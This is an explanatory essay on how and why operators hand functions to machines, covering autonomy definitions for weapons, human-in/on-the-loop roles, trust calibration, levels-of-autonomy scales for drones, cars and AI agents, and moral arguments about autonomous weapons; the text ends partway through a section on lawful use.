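# Why operators delegate functions to machines or keep control themselves

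## Delegating a function to a machine: the basic ideas

The operator of an armed drone must fly it to an area, search the ground, choose a target and strike. Machines can now do some or all of this work, and an operator may be able to hand it over in stages, starting with the flying and then perhaps the search, while keeping the choice of target and the strike. Airline pilots, drivers and people who supervise AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) face similar choices. Engineers and psychologists have studied how to divide such work between people and machines since at least the 1960s. Philosophers, lawyers and human rights groups have since taken up the question because of the prospect of weapons that pick their own targets.

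An operator is a person who uses or supervises a machine in a task and can give it functions or take them back. A function is a part of the task that someone can assign separately. One rough division is flying, searching, choosing and striking, each of which can be divided further. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) lists several smaller functions: acquiring, tracking and identifying possible targets, cueing them to the operator, ranking selected targets by priority, timing the shot, and guiding the munition over the last stretch. The directive allows a machine to do all of these while the operator still decides what to attack.

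How finely a task is divided between operator and machine matters most when choosing a target. The Department of Defense considers the choice the operator's if they picked an individual target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not if they picked only a type of target. So an operator who sends the drone against four tanks on a certain road has kept the choice. Ordering it to attack any tank of a given model within ten kilometres would delegate the choice to the drone, even if it ended up hitting the same tanks. Some homing missiles are borderline cases because they lock on to a target only after launch. The Department still considers the choice the operator's if tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that the missile's seeker will find only the targets the operator picked.

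Delegating a function means letting the machine carry it out, which differs from taking the machine's advice. Suppose the drone's software outlines a truck on the screen and recommends a strike, and the operator studies the truck and decides. The operator has delegated the detection but has only taken advice about the strike. An operator who approves every recommendation at a glance still formally makes the decision, but has in practice delegated most of it. Automation bias is researchers' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

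Automation is the broad term for machines doing such work. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the American aviation regulator's design standard, defines it as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. A definition from 2000, quoted in the textbook chapter *Automation*, also covers machines that take over only part of a function, or that do work a human could conceivably have done but never did.

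Writers disagree more about autonomy. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (Hagos, El Alami and Rawat, 2024) distinguishes autonomy, which involves learning, adaptation and reasoning, from traditional automation, which follows rules programmed in advance. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), distinguishes automatic from autonomous robots by their environment. In his terms, an automatic robot runs through a set sequence in a structured setting, like an arm painting a car, while an autonomous robot adjusts to what its sensors pick up in an open setting, though a program still controls it. The Department of Defense's directive instead classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

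These tests can give different results for the same machine. Human Rights Watch classes the Phalanx, a ship's gun that detects and shoots at incoming missiles, as automatic. But it would count as autonomous under the directive whenever it can fire without an operator's command. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees a critical gap here because the Pentagon is pushing AI into weapons while nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

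For comparing drones with cars or software, autonomy can be defined more simply as the extent to which a machine performs a function without human input during the task. Researchers have tried to capture degrees of autonomy in numbered scales. Autonomy describes a particular function rather than the whole machine, since a drone can navigate entirely by itself but have no autonomy over its weapon.

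### Supervision and the loop

Delegation rarely ends the operator's work. The engineer Thomas Sheridan described supervisory control, in which a human programs a computer from time to time and continually receives information from it, while the computer keeps the process running. In some systems, the machine runs on its own while the human watches and steps in when something needs to change. In others, the machine carries out an order, reports back and waits for the next one. According to *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), when a machine performs a task completely, the operator gets an additional and obligatory task of monitoring.

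The most common shorthand for the operator's remaining role is a position relative to "the loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons into three categories on this basis, each with a near equivalent in the American directive.

| Position of the human | What the weapon can do | Nearest term in the 2023 directive | In the drone's case |
|---|---|---|---|
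| In the loop | Select targets and deliver force only with a human command | Semi-autonomous weapon system | The drone shows a truck and waits for the order to strike |
| On the loop | Select targets and deliver force while an operator watches and can override | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | The drone announces a strike and goes ahead unless the operator stops it |
| Out of the loop | Select targets and deliver force without any human input or interaction | Autonomous weapon system | The drone loses its radio link, finds a truck and strikes |

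The two sets of terms do not match exactly. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that an earlier version of the directive used "autonomous weapon system" for both supervised and unsupervised weapons, and the 2023 text does the same. "Semi-autonomous" also allows less human control than "in the loop" suggests, because the operator has to pick the target but may let the machine determine when to fire.

The same distinction applies outside warfare. A user is in the loop if an AI agent asks them before each payment, and on the loop if the agent pays unless they cancel within a minute. Because the terms describe a person's role in a particular function, one person can hold several positions at once. The drone operator may approve each strike, supervise the search with a veto, and have no part in keeping the aircraft level.

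A human on the loop may have only nominal control. The C-RAM, a land-based version of the Phalanx, shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, and the writer Peter W. Singer, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, put the time for overriding it at half a second. Human Rights Watch therefore counts a weapon as "fully autonomous" even with a human on the loop, if supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. This is a sensible correction, but it makes the test depend on more than the weapon's design. An engineer can tell from the design whether a veto exists, but whether a human can use it effectively depends on time, information and workload. People who argue for "meaningful human control" want a standard that covers those as well.

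Official usage has been shifting. Before the directive was revised in 2023, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in the Department's policy and that the directive did not require a human in the loop. The phrase does appear in the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report from that June, the doctrine describes current practice as a human in the loop initiating actions and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would move the human from in the loop to on the loop, although a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono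 ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the report, adds that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive's definitions are therefore best read as those of 2023.

### Trust, reliance and misuse

Whether an operator hands over a function depends partly on trust. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of using the machine. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. The drone operator believes that the search software recognised most vehicles in training, comes to trust it, plans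 to use it tonight, and switches it on.

In Lee and See's account, trust guides reliance but does not determine it. The chain can break at any link. Operators may trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or engaging it may take more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill matter too. An overloaded operator might hand the search to software they distrust, and a skilled pilot might keep flying by hand even with an autopilot they think excellent.

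Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can really do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Lee and See add two finer measures. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. If the drone's software recognises nearly every truck in daylight but only half of them in fog, an operator whose trust barely drops in fog has poor resolution. Functional specificity is how far trust distinguishes one function from another, so that the operator can trust the navigation and doubt the target recognition. An operator who decides function by function what to delegate needs this specificity, because they can't choose which functions to hand over from a single overall opinion of the drone.

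The standard vocabulary for reliance that goes right or wrong comes from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, of the Catholic University of America and the Honeywell Technology Center. They distinguish four things:

- Use is the voluntary activation or disengagement of automation by operators. Switching the autopilot off is as much a case of use as switching it on.
- Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.
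- Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation. Lee and See's example is a group of paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits the controllers might have brought.
- Abuse is the automation of functions by designers, and its introduction by managers, without due regard for the consequences for human performance.

Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse largely to false alarms, which even a good detector can produce in large numbers when its targets are rare. Suppose the drone's software scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 10 are missile launchers. It catches 99 per cent of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of the other vehicles. The operator receives about 10 correct alarms and about 200 false ones, so only about one alarm in 21 is real. An operator who learns to ignore the alarms is neglecting a detector that misses almost no launchers.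 Parasuraman and Riley say the fault often lies with whoever set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the targets are.

Unlike the other terms, abuse describes a decision made by someone other than the operator. A commander commits it, for example, by assigning eight drones to one person because the software can fly them all, without asking whether one person can watch eight video feeds. The operator's job is then whatever the software does not do. Parasuraman and Riley warn that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. It also makes an operator's behaviour harder to interpret. Use in their sense is voluntary, so a person who relies on a machine because a manager removed the alternative has not chosen to delegate. The American directive partly protects that choice by requiring the interface to give trained operators clear procedures for activating and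 deactivating functions.

In *The more you know*, a paper on highly automated driving, Kraus et al. (2019) describe calibrated trust as trust that exactly matches the system's objective capabilities and actual performance, and they treat the absence of both misuse and disuse as a sign of it. If Lee and See are right about the chain from belief to behaviour, calibration and use are less closely linked than this implies. An operator can judge a machine perfectly and still fail to use it because the controls are slow, or rely on it too heavily at the end of a twelve-hour shift.

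### Three questions about delegation

People often confuse three questions about delegation: why operators say they delegate functions or keep them, what operators do when they have the choice, and whether delegation turns out well. The answers may not match. Imagine a drone operator who says they always keep the decision to strike, because a person should answer for it. On a busy night, the same operator approves thirty machine recommendations in a row, spending two seconds on each, and all thirty strikes hit military vehicles. The explanation may be sincere, but the behaviour is close to full delegation, and the results are excellent if judged by the number of hits.

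"Turning out well" has a performance part and a moral part. Performance covers accuracy, speed, safety, and the load on the operator, but someone still has to choose a standard for it. The Department of Defense aims to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives, and it rules out the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach by never firing. On the moral part, some critics of autonomous weapons hold that a person ought to weigh each decision to kill. If they are right, something went wrong on that busy night even though every strike hit a military vehicle. Someone who holds that only the consequences for soldiers and civilians matter would not object to the two-second approvals themselves. More data on accuracy would not settle that disagreement.

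Each kind of evidence suits some of these questions better than others. Interviews let operators explain their reasons in their own words, including reasons a researcher would not have thought to ask about, such as a commander's expectations or an awkward menu. But they usually involve few people, who may justify their conduct with reasons they made up afterwards. Surveys cover far more people and can compare many functions in the same terms. However, they mostly record attitudes and intentions, often towards machines the respondents have never used, and Lee and See's chain gives reason to expect a gap between those answers and behaviour.

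In experiments, researchers observe behaviour directly. By randomly varying one thing, such as the reliability of the drone's software, they can find out whether it causes people to delegate more or to perform better. But experiments are less realistic, because mistakes in a simulator don't kill anyone and a session may last only an hour. Records of deployed systems come from situations with real stakes. They show when operators switched a function on, how often they overrode it and what it hit, but seldom the operators' reasons. They can also mislead about results. If operators use the automation mainly in clear weather, it will have a better safety record than manual control even if it is no safer.

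Each of these methods can supply facts relevant to the moral question, but none can answer it alone. Researchers can learn from a log that the operator had two seconds to decide, and from an interview that the operator did not know how the software told a truck from an ambulance. They still need moral argument to judge whether a person in that position really decided anything and can fairly be blamed for a mistake.

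## Scales of autonomy and what they leave out

The terms in, on and out of the loop give an operator only three positions. Engineers drew up a finer scale well before the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles, especially the vehicles' sensors and mechanical arms. They described ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. The table paraphrases the later and better-known wording in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

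| Level | What the computer does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Makes every decision and carries it out |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses one and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses one and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Decides whether to follow it, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | Approves or refuses |
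| 6 | Carries out its choice unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time | Vetoes or lets it pass |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if it decides to | Hears what the computer chooses to report |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the operator | Nothing |

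Up to level 4 the computer only advises, and from level 5 it carries out the action. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the operator is told. The scale therefore combines two questions, who acts and who is informed.

For an operator, the biggest changes come between levels 5 and 7, which differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. At level 5 the machine waits for approval, at level 6 it acts unless the operator vetoes the action, and at level 7 the operator learns of the action afterwards and can at best correct it.

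Suppose a drone's software proposes 100 actions in a shift, 95 of them right and 5 wrong. The operator is busy and reviews 80 per cent of each kind in time, but judges all of those correctly.

| Arrangement | Right actions carried out | Wrong actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action (level 5) | 76 | 0 |
| Veto within a time limit (level 6) | 95 | 1 |
| Information afterwards (level 7) | 95 | 5 |

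Compared with a veto, requiring approval prevents one wrong action and loses 19 right ones. Requiring approval is therefore better only if a wrong action does more than 19 times as much harm as a missed right one, which is plausible for a missile strike but unlikely for a change of camera angle. This also holds only if the operator checks the proposals, since approving all 100 at a glance gives the same result as level 7.

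In the 1978 wording of level 6, the computer informs the human in plenty of time to stop the action. The 2000 wording specifies only a restricted time, which would include even the half-second an operator has to override the C-RAM gun.

### Four stages instead of one scale

The ten levels mostly describe how a decision gets made and carried out. They have much less to offer on the work that comes before a decision, such as pointing a sensor or interpreting what it picks up. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided a task into four stages, based on a simple model of how people process information, and let each stage have its own level of automation:

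- Acquiring information means sensing and registering data. At a low level, a machine might only move a camera where the operator points it. At a higher level it sorts or highlights the data, and at a higher level still it filters them, so that the operator never sees some of them.
- Analysing information means drawing inferences from the data. A display that projects an aircraft's course a few minutes ahead automates part of this stage.
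- Deciding means choosing between possible actions, and here the ten levels apply directly.
- Acting means carrying out the choice. A photocopier that sorts and staples the pages has more automation at this stage than one that only prints them.

A decision depends on how much each outcome matters as well as on the analysis. If software estimates a 70 per cent chance that a truck carries weapons, someone still has to decide whether 70 per cent is enough to attack it. Analysis and decision are easy to confuse because a good analysis can seem to leave only one option.

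Parasuraman and colleagues intended the model as a procedure for designers. A designer first picks the stages to automate and a provisional level for each, then checks how these choices would affect the user's mental workload, situation awareness (knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next), complacency, and loss of skills through lack of practice. If the design passes this check, the designer considers how reliable the automation is, how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be, and how easily the parts fit together. The designer then adjusts the levels and repeats the checks.

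The procedure can lead to different levels of automation at different stages. For air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues favoured high levels for gathering and analysing information, provided the automation was reliable. For risky decisions, they thought the computer should at most suggest an option (level 4). They accepted higher levels where a person has no time to respond, as when a combat aircraft is about to hit the ground and its pilot has not reacted.

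### Scoring a drone mission

Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020), in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, describe a river rescue in enough detail to score it on a scale of autonomy. The rescue uses DroneResponse, a system of cooperating drones that they were developing with emergency crews. Firefighters mark the part of the river to search, and the drones take off and fly their search patterns while a map shows where each one is. Each drone runs its camera images through a computer vision model. When a drone's confidence that it has found the victim passes a preset threshold, it raises an alert and starts tracking the person. The drone commander checks the images and confirms the sighting. The incident commander then directs a crew in a boat to the victim.

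Agrawal and colleagues did not score the mission themselves, but the ten levels give roughly the following result for the rescue:

| Stage | What happens | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The drones fly and film without asking for approval, and the map always shows their position and state | 7 |
| Analysing information | The vision model checks every image and alerts the commander only above the threshold | 9 |
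| Deciding | The drone proposes one person as the victim, and the commanders decide whether to send the boat | 4 |
| Acting | The crew steers the boat and pulls the victim out | 1 |

Some of these scores are debatable. The levels were written for decisions and actions, so applying them to filming and image analysis stretches them a little. Someone else might give the analysis a 7 if the commander watched every video feed as well as the alerts.

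The four scores average 5.25. Level 5 means that the computer acts once the operator approves, and no stage of the rescue works like that. The average also doesn't show which stage is the one where a mistake could most easily go unnoticed. The commanders have full authority over the rescue, but they decide only on the candidates that the software passes on to them. If branches partly cover the victim and the model's confidence stays just under the threshold, no alert appears and the commanders have nothing to decide.

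A very different system could have the same average. A firefighter might steer the camera by hand (level 1), while the software marks one likely victim for the firefighter to accept or reject (level 4). The software then decides whether to drop a life jacket and whether to report that decision (level 9). If it releases the jacket, it tells the firefighter afterward (level 7). The four numbers are the same, but here the person controls the search and the machine decides whether to drop the jacket. Averaging is doubtful anyway, because the levels are ranks and may not be equally spaced. The highest score is no more informative, since it is 9 for both systems.

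The scores also depend on the function. The same drone decides for itself to start tracking the victim and then reports it. That decision about its own flight is level 7, while the decision to send a boat, which can come within the same minute, is level 4. Agrawal and colleagues also describe a more restricted setting in which the drone has to ask before it starts tracking, which would be level 5.

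Weapons also vary in which of their functions are autonomous. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) treats a weapon's trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility as separate functions. By its account, precision-guided munitions have autonomous mobility and triggering, and in some cases navigation, but a person does the targeting. Samsung's SGR-1 sentry gun uses motion detectors to target autonomously, but its other three functions are not autonomous. Ranking these weapons by autonomy would require deciding which function matters most. Critics of autonomous weapons would presumably choose targeting, while an engineer worried about collisions might choose navigation.

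### Scales for cars and AI agents

The best-known scale outside research is the one for cars published by SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers. At level 0 the driver does all the driving, although the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. The car controls either steering or speed at level 1 and both at level 2, but the driver has to watch the road at both levels. At level 3 the car does all the driving in certain conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the driver must take over when the car signals. A level 4 car can also bring itself to safety if something goes wrong, so nobody has to be ready to take over, but it still drives only in certain areas or conditions. A level 5 car can drive wherever a human could.

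The change that matters most to drivers comes between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 car may steer and brake for an hour without help, but its driver has to supervise throughout. At level 3 the driver may look away but must be able to take over again. The driver's role is the same at levels 4 and 5, which differ only in the range of places and conditions in which the car can drive. The SAE scale thus ranks automation partly by what the human does and partly by what the car can do. It rates the feature in use and so avoids the common mistake of rating the whole vehicle. The same car can be at level 2 on the motorway and level 0 in town.

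Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define their levels entirely by the role of the user. The Human Agency Scale, which researchers have used in surveys of workers, likewise starts from the human's part in a task. Feng and colleagues show how their levels work with a single agent that has the same model, the same tools and the same request in every case, which is to research the use of generative AI in the United States:

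- Level 1, operator: The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises a report when asked.
- Level 2, collaborator: The user and the agent agree on a plan and divide the work. The user might leave the reading to the agent and keep the data analysis, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
- Level 3, consultant: The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user which literature to explore further. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over directly.
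- Level 4, approver: The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. It might need a password for a database, or want a yes or no to the report format it has picked.
- Level 5, observer: The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read a log of its activity and shut it down, but cannot steer it.

"Operator" here covers only users who direct the work themselves, which is narrower than its meaning elsewhere. A user can also be another AI agent.

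Feng and colleagues can treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability because the agent itself stays the same from level to level. Someone could make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a simple one run calculations all day unsupervised. Carmakers can't do the same with the SAE scale, because changing the driver's role doesn't give a level 2 car the level 4 ability to reach safety without the driver's help.

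Each level on the scale for agents describes the role that the designer gave the user, which may differ from what the user actually does. A level 4 agent that needs one click before it sends a payment ranks below a level 5 agent that needs none, but if the user always clicks, the two carry much the same risk. Feng and colleagues make this point about agents that earn money, and they list meaningless rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem at level 4.

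### The dispute over levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommends that the US Department of Defense abandon levels of autonomy altogether. The Board, which gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of such levels and called them counter-productive.

The Board objected to levels partly because they draw attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. It also thought they suggest that designers can build a vehicle to operate at one level for an entire mission. In practice, a mission consists of many functions, some of them simultaneous, and a person may control one while the computer handles another, as in the river rescue. The Board also objected to using levels as a development plan, with each level a step towards the next. In its view, this had led to designs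 that offered particular functions but coped poorly with the unexpected.

The Board instead wanted designers to ask which person in the chain of command a function serves, such as the operator of a single vehicle, a team leader or the mission commander. It also wanted them to ask how the division of work changes between phases of the mission, and to state what the design gives up. For instance, software that is excellent in expected situations may be brittle in unexpected ones. In the river rescue, the first question would separate the drone commander's check of the images from the incident commander's decision about the boat, and the second would separate the search from the tracking that follows it. The trade-offs would include the vision model's threshold, since a high one reduces false alarms for the drone commander but makes the drones more likely to miss someone in the water.

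In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) take the Board's conclusions further. The Board still described autonomy as a continuum, from complete human control to a system with only high-level supervision. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that one scale is not enough, because "autonomy" has at least two meanings: self-sufficiency, which is a machine's ability to manage a task without help, and self-directedness, which is its freedom from outside control.

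A machine can be self-sufficient (able to work by itself) without being self-directed (free to do so), or the reverse. Early Mars rovers were high in self-sufficiency but low in self-directedness, because a mistake would have been so costly that NASA had a large team of engineers direct them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. They call the opposite case, in which a machine has more freedom than its abilities justify, over-trust. A machine low in both is a burden to its operators. A machine high in both can still cause trouble if the people working with it do not understand what it is doing.

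If they are right, an operator cannot decide from a single number whether to delegate more. Suppose two drones both ask for approval before tracking a person, but one's vision model is nearly always right and the other's often mistakes logs for swimmers. Both drones are at the same level of autonomy, but only the first drone's operator has a good reason to raise it. This objection applies more to the SAE scale than to the scale for AI agents, which largely avoids it because Feng and colleagues measure only self-directedness and treat capability separately.

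Bradshaw and colleagues give seven further reasons for distrusting levels. Perhaps the most damaging is that the levels do not always form a clear order. On the ten-level scale, a machine that reports only when asked ranks below one that decides for itself when to report. Yet the second machine may keep its operator better informed, if it reports everything important and the first machine's operator never thinks to ask. They also object that levels treat different kinds of work, such as reasoning and acting, as interchangeable. Handing work to a machine creates new work, as when the drone commander has to check sightings that a firefighter on the bank would have seen directly, but treating work as interchangeable encourages the belief that everything else stays the same. Several of the other reasons are that levels give designers too little help with teamwork, including how a machine should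 show what it is doing and why.

People who defend the scales can concede much of this. The Board itself, in a passage that Bradshaw and colleagues quote, wrote that people often misinterpret Sheridan's levels as meaning that a vehicle operates at a single level or that an operator delegates a complete task. Sheridan wrote in 2000 that others had taken the published levels more seriously than he expected. The ten levels still describe one decision at one moment well. For example, an operator can act on a statement as exact as "The drone acts unless you veto it within ten seconds."

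Scales are also useful for comparison. To test whether a veto works worse than an approval, an experimenter has to define both and keep everything else the same. Rules need such definitions too. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its tools and environment. A developer would have to apply again after a significant change to the tools or environment. Other developers could use the certificate to tell whether an agent will wait for instructions or act without them, which matters when agents from different companies work together.

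The proposed test for the certificates shows how hard it is to separate autonomy from capability. The evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds user involvement until the agent completes enough of its tasks. The amount of help it needed determines its level. But this measures the agent's capability to work without a user. A very capable agent designed to consult the user at every step might succeed without help if the test lets it continue, and be rated level 5 although it was built for level 3. To avoid this, the test would also have to record what help the agent asks for.

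On design, the two sides disagree less than the Board's language suggests. The Board wanted designers to state which functions go to the human and which to the computer. The four-stage model already requires this for each stage, and doing the same for each function and phase of a mission would meet most of the Board's complaint about single levels. It would not answer the objection about teamwork. Two drones could have identical scores at every stage even if one draws a red circle around the shape it takes for a person and the other only sounds an alarm. Operators would find the first much easier to supervise, but the scores would not show why.

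### Changing the level during the task

All these scales describe how operator and machine share the work, but they do not specify who sets the arrangement or whether it can change. In 2007 Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman suggested letting the operator set it during the task, much as a supervisor delegates to experienced staff. They called this the playbook approach, after the set moves that a sports team practises. A coach can call a play without telling each player where to run, and can still change a detail for a particular match.

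The machine and the operator share a set of plays, each made up of smaller tasks. In the river rescue, "search this stretch" might include dividing the water between the drones, choosing their heights and planning their return. The operator can call the play and leave the details to the software, or set some of them, for instance by sending one drone to the outer bank, where victims tend to get caught in tree roots. Miller and Parasuraman distinguished several kinds of instruction: a goal, a full plan, a particular action that the plan must include, a limit such as "stay above 20 metres", or a priority such as speed over battery life. The software works out the rest and reports a conflict if the instructions can't be carried out together.

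The operator chooses how much to delegate each time, and may delegate a lot in one part of the task and almost nothing in another, but this takes effort. Miller and Parasuraman described a trade-off among how much the human and machine can achieve together, how much work the human has to do, and how unpredictable the machine is to the human. For a given level of achievement, an operator who specifies less has less work but also knows less about what the machine will do. For example, "Search this stretch" takes a second to say, but the operator doesn't know which drone will go where.

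Researchers call automation adaptable if the operator changes the level, as with a playbook, and adaptive if the machine does. An adaptive system might take over a function when the operator's performance drops, a sensor detects signs of overload, or a particular event occurs, such as a missile warning. The US Navy was working on adaptive automation for cockpits in the early 1990s, and *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) brought together interim research and guidelines. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan later listed ten challenges for people supervising military systems, with adaptive automation and finding appropriate levels of automation as separate items.

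Agrawal and colleagues describe both adaptable and adaptive autonomy. A drone normally flies home when its battery runs low, but an operator may forbid this while the drone is doing something critical, which makes its autonomy adaptable. In another case, drawn from talks with the US Navy, a drone that can float has found someone who fell overboard, and no other drone or rescue crew is nearby. The system itself would switch off the return home so that the drone lands on the water when its battery dies and serves as a beacon. This is adaptive because the system makes the change, although a human could reverse it.

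Adaptable automation leaves changes to the operator, who therefore knows what has changed. But adjusting the machine takes attention, and an overloaded operator has the least to spare when handing over a function would help most. Adaptive automation can relieve that operator without being asked. However, it may misjudge the situation, and an operator who misses the change may, for example, think they are flying an aircraft when the automation is, or the reverse. Bradshaw and colleagues are sceptical of schemes in which software assigns tasks to whichever person or machine is available, because people and machines share many functions and moving one disrupts the others. They also insist that only people decide how much authority a machine gets. On that view, an adaptive system uses authority that its designers or commanders granted in advance, possibly without giving the operator any say.

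Whether a drone is adaptable or adaptive affects how to read the records of what its operator does. If an adaptable drone tracked someone without requesting approval, and its operator had given it that permission an hour earlier, the log is evidence that the operator was willing to delegate tracking. The same entry from an adaptive drone might mean only that the software classified the operator as too busy. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs a log that records whether the operator or the software changed the setting, as well as what the setting was.

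## Moral arguments for and against delegation

Whether anyone should have given a drone permission to act is a moral question, which a complete log of who gave permission would not settle. Philosophers, military officers and humanitarian organisations have debated it mainly for weapons, especially the choice of whom to attack, while hardly anyone objects to a drone keeping itself level.

Some objections to delegation are contingent, which means they would no longer apply if the machine were good enough. For example, the objection that software mistakes farmers for fighters would no longer apply if the software stopped making that mistake. Objections in principle would remain even if the machine made fewer mistakes than the best human operator. The difference also matters for law. *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the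 pace of change as a major problem for any ban based on the technology of the day. Opponents of such a ban can always reply that machines may one day outperform humans.

### Sparing one's own people

In 2010 the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that armed forces have a duty to use uncrewed aircraft. In outline:

1. A person who orders someone to achieve a good goal must not expose them to a lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot.
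2. Uncrewed aircraft can achieve some good military goals as well as crewed ones, without risk to a pilot.
3. Commanders therefore ought to use uncrewed aircraft for those goals, other things being equal.

Strawser called the opening premise the principle of unnecessary risk. It is hard to reject in ordinary cases. For example, a police chief wrongs an officer by sending them to open a suspicious parcel when a bomb disposal robot is available.

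Strawser had in mind remotely piloted aircraft. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) observed that a similar argument supports a duty to use fully autonomous weapons, and they found it compelling, although their paper is mostly an attack on such weapons. The argument is weaker for autonomous weapons because remote control already takes the pilot out of the aircraft. Letting the aircraft also choose its targets protects nobody further, unless the operator has to stay near the front to maintain the radio link. The principle also applies only to means that do not violate justice or make the world worse, so anyone who thinks it unjust to let a machine choose whom to kill can accept the principle and still reject autonomous weapons.

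Sparing soldiers may also shift danger onto civilians. Suppose that soldiers clearing a village would lose four of their own and kill two civilians, while machines would kill three civilians and no soldiers would die. Using machines would cut total deaths from six to three but raise the civilians' risk by half. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, consider the fair redistribution of risk the crucial moral question about autonomous weapons. They work within just war theory, which does not simply add up deaths, so on their approach the lower total would not be enough to justify the machines to the villagers. If the machines killed only one civilian, both soldiers and villagers would be safer and this objection would no longer apply. Simpson and Müller expect some autonomous weapons to distribute risk fairly.

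### Obeying the laws of war

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could treat civilians better than soldiers do. Soldiers break the laws of war partly because they are frightened, angry or exhausted. A machine has none of these states, and it need not shoot first to save itself. If engineers can also make it recognise lawful targets at least as well as real soldiers do, even if imperfectly, it will commit fewer violations, and armies ought to prefer it.

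One reply is that Arkin is wrong to blame emotion for atrocities. *Crimes of Dispassion* points to the systematic violence of colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide. A machine that feels no rage also feels no pity, and it would carry out an atrocity as steadily as a lawful attack if its commander set it up to do so. Arkin's argument therefore works best for armies that want to obey the law but fail under stress, and offers little reassurance about armies that do not want to obey it.

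Whether machines meet the condition about recognising targets is an empirical question. According to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, the evaluation company Vals gave hypothetical cases to AI models from eight developers. The models regularly marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as military targets. Shown satellite images of a school in Minab, Iran, where a strike in 2026 killed more than 100 children, many marked it as a military target too. Anthropic, whose models did worst, said that the test measured image recognition and not competence in a real operation. It also said that today's most advanced AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The models tested were general-purpose, and software trained for a particular weapon might do much better. Testing Arkin's claim would require giving the same images to soldiers,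 preferably soldiers who had not slept the night before.

### Deptula and Omand on lawful use

In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula, a retired US Air Force general who ran the operation that enforced a no-fly zone over northern Iraq, draws on his command experience to argue that a ban on these weapons would lead to more deaths, including civilian deaths. He reasons that experienced operators who know the law will use the weapons within suitable controls, that better sensors and target recognition will reduce mistaken attacks, and that faster decisions will shorten wars. He also points out that Russia and China are developing the weapons anyway.

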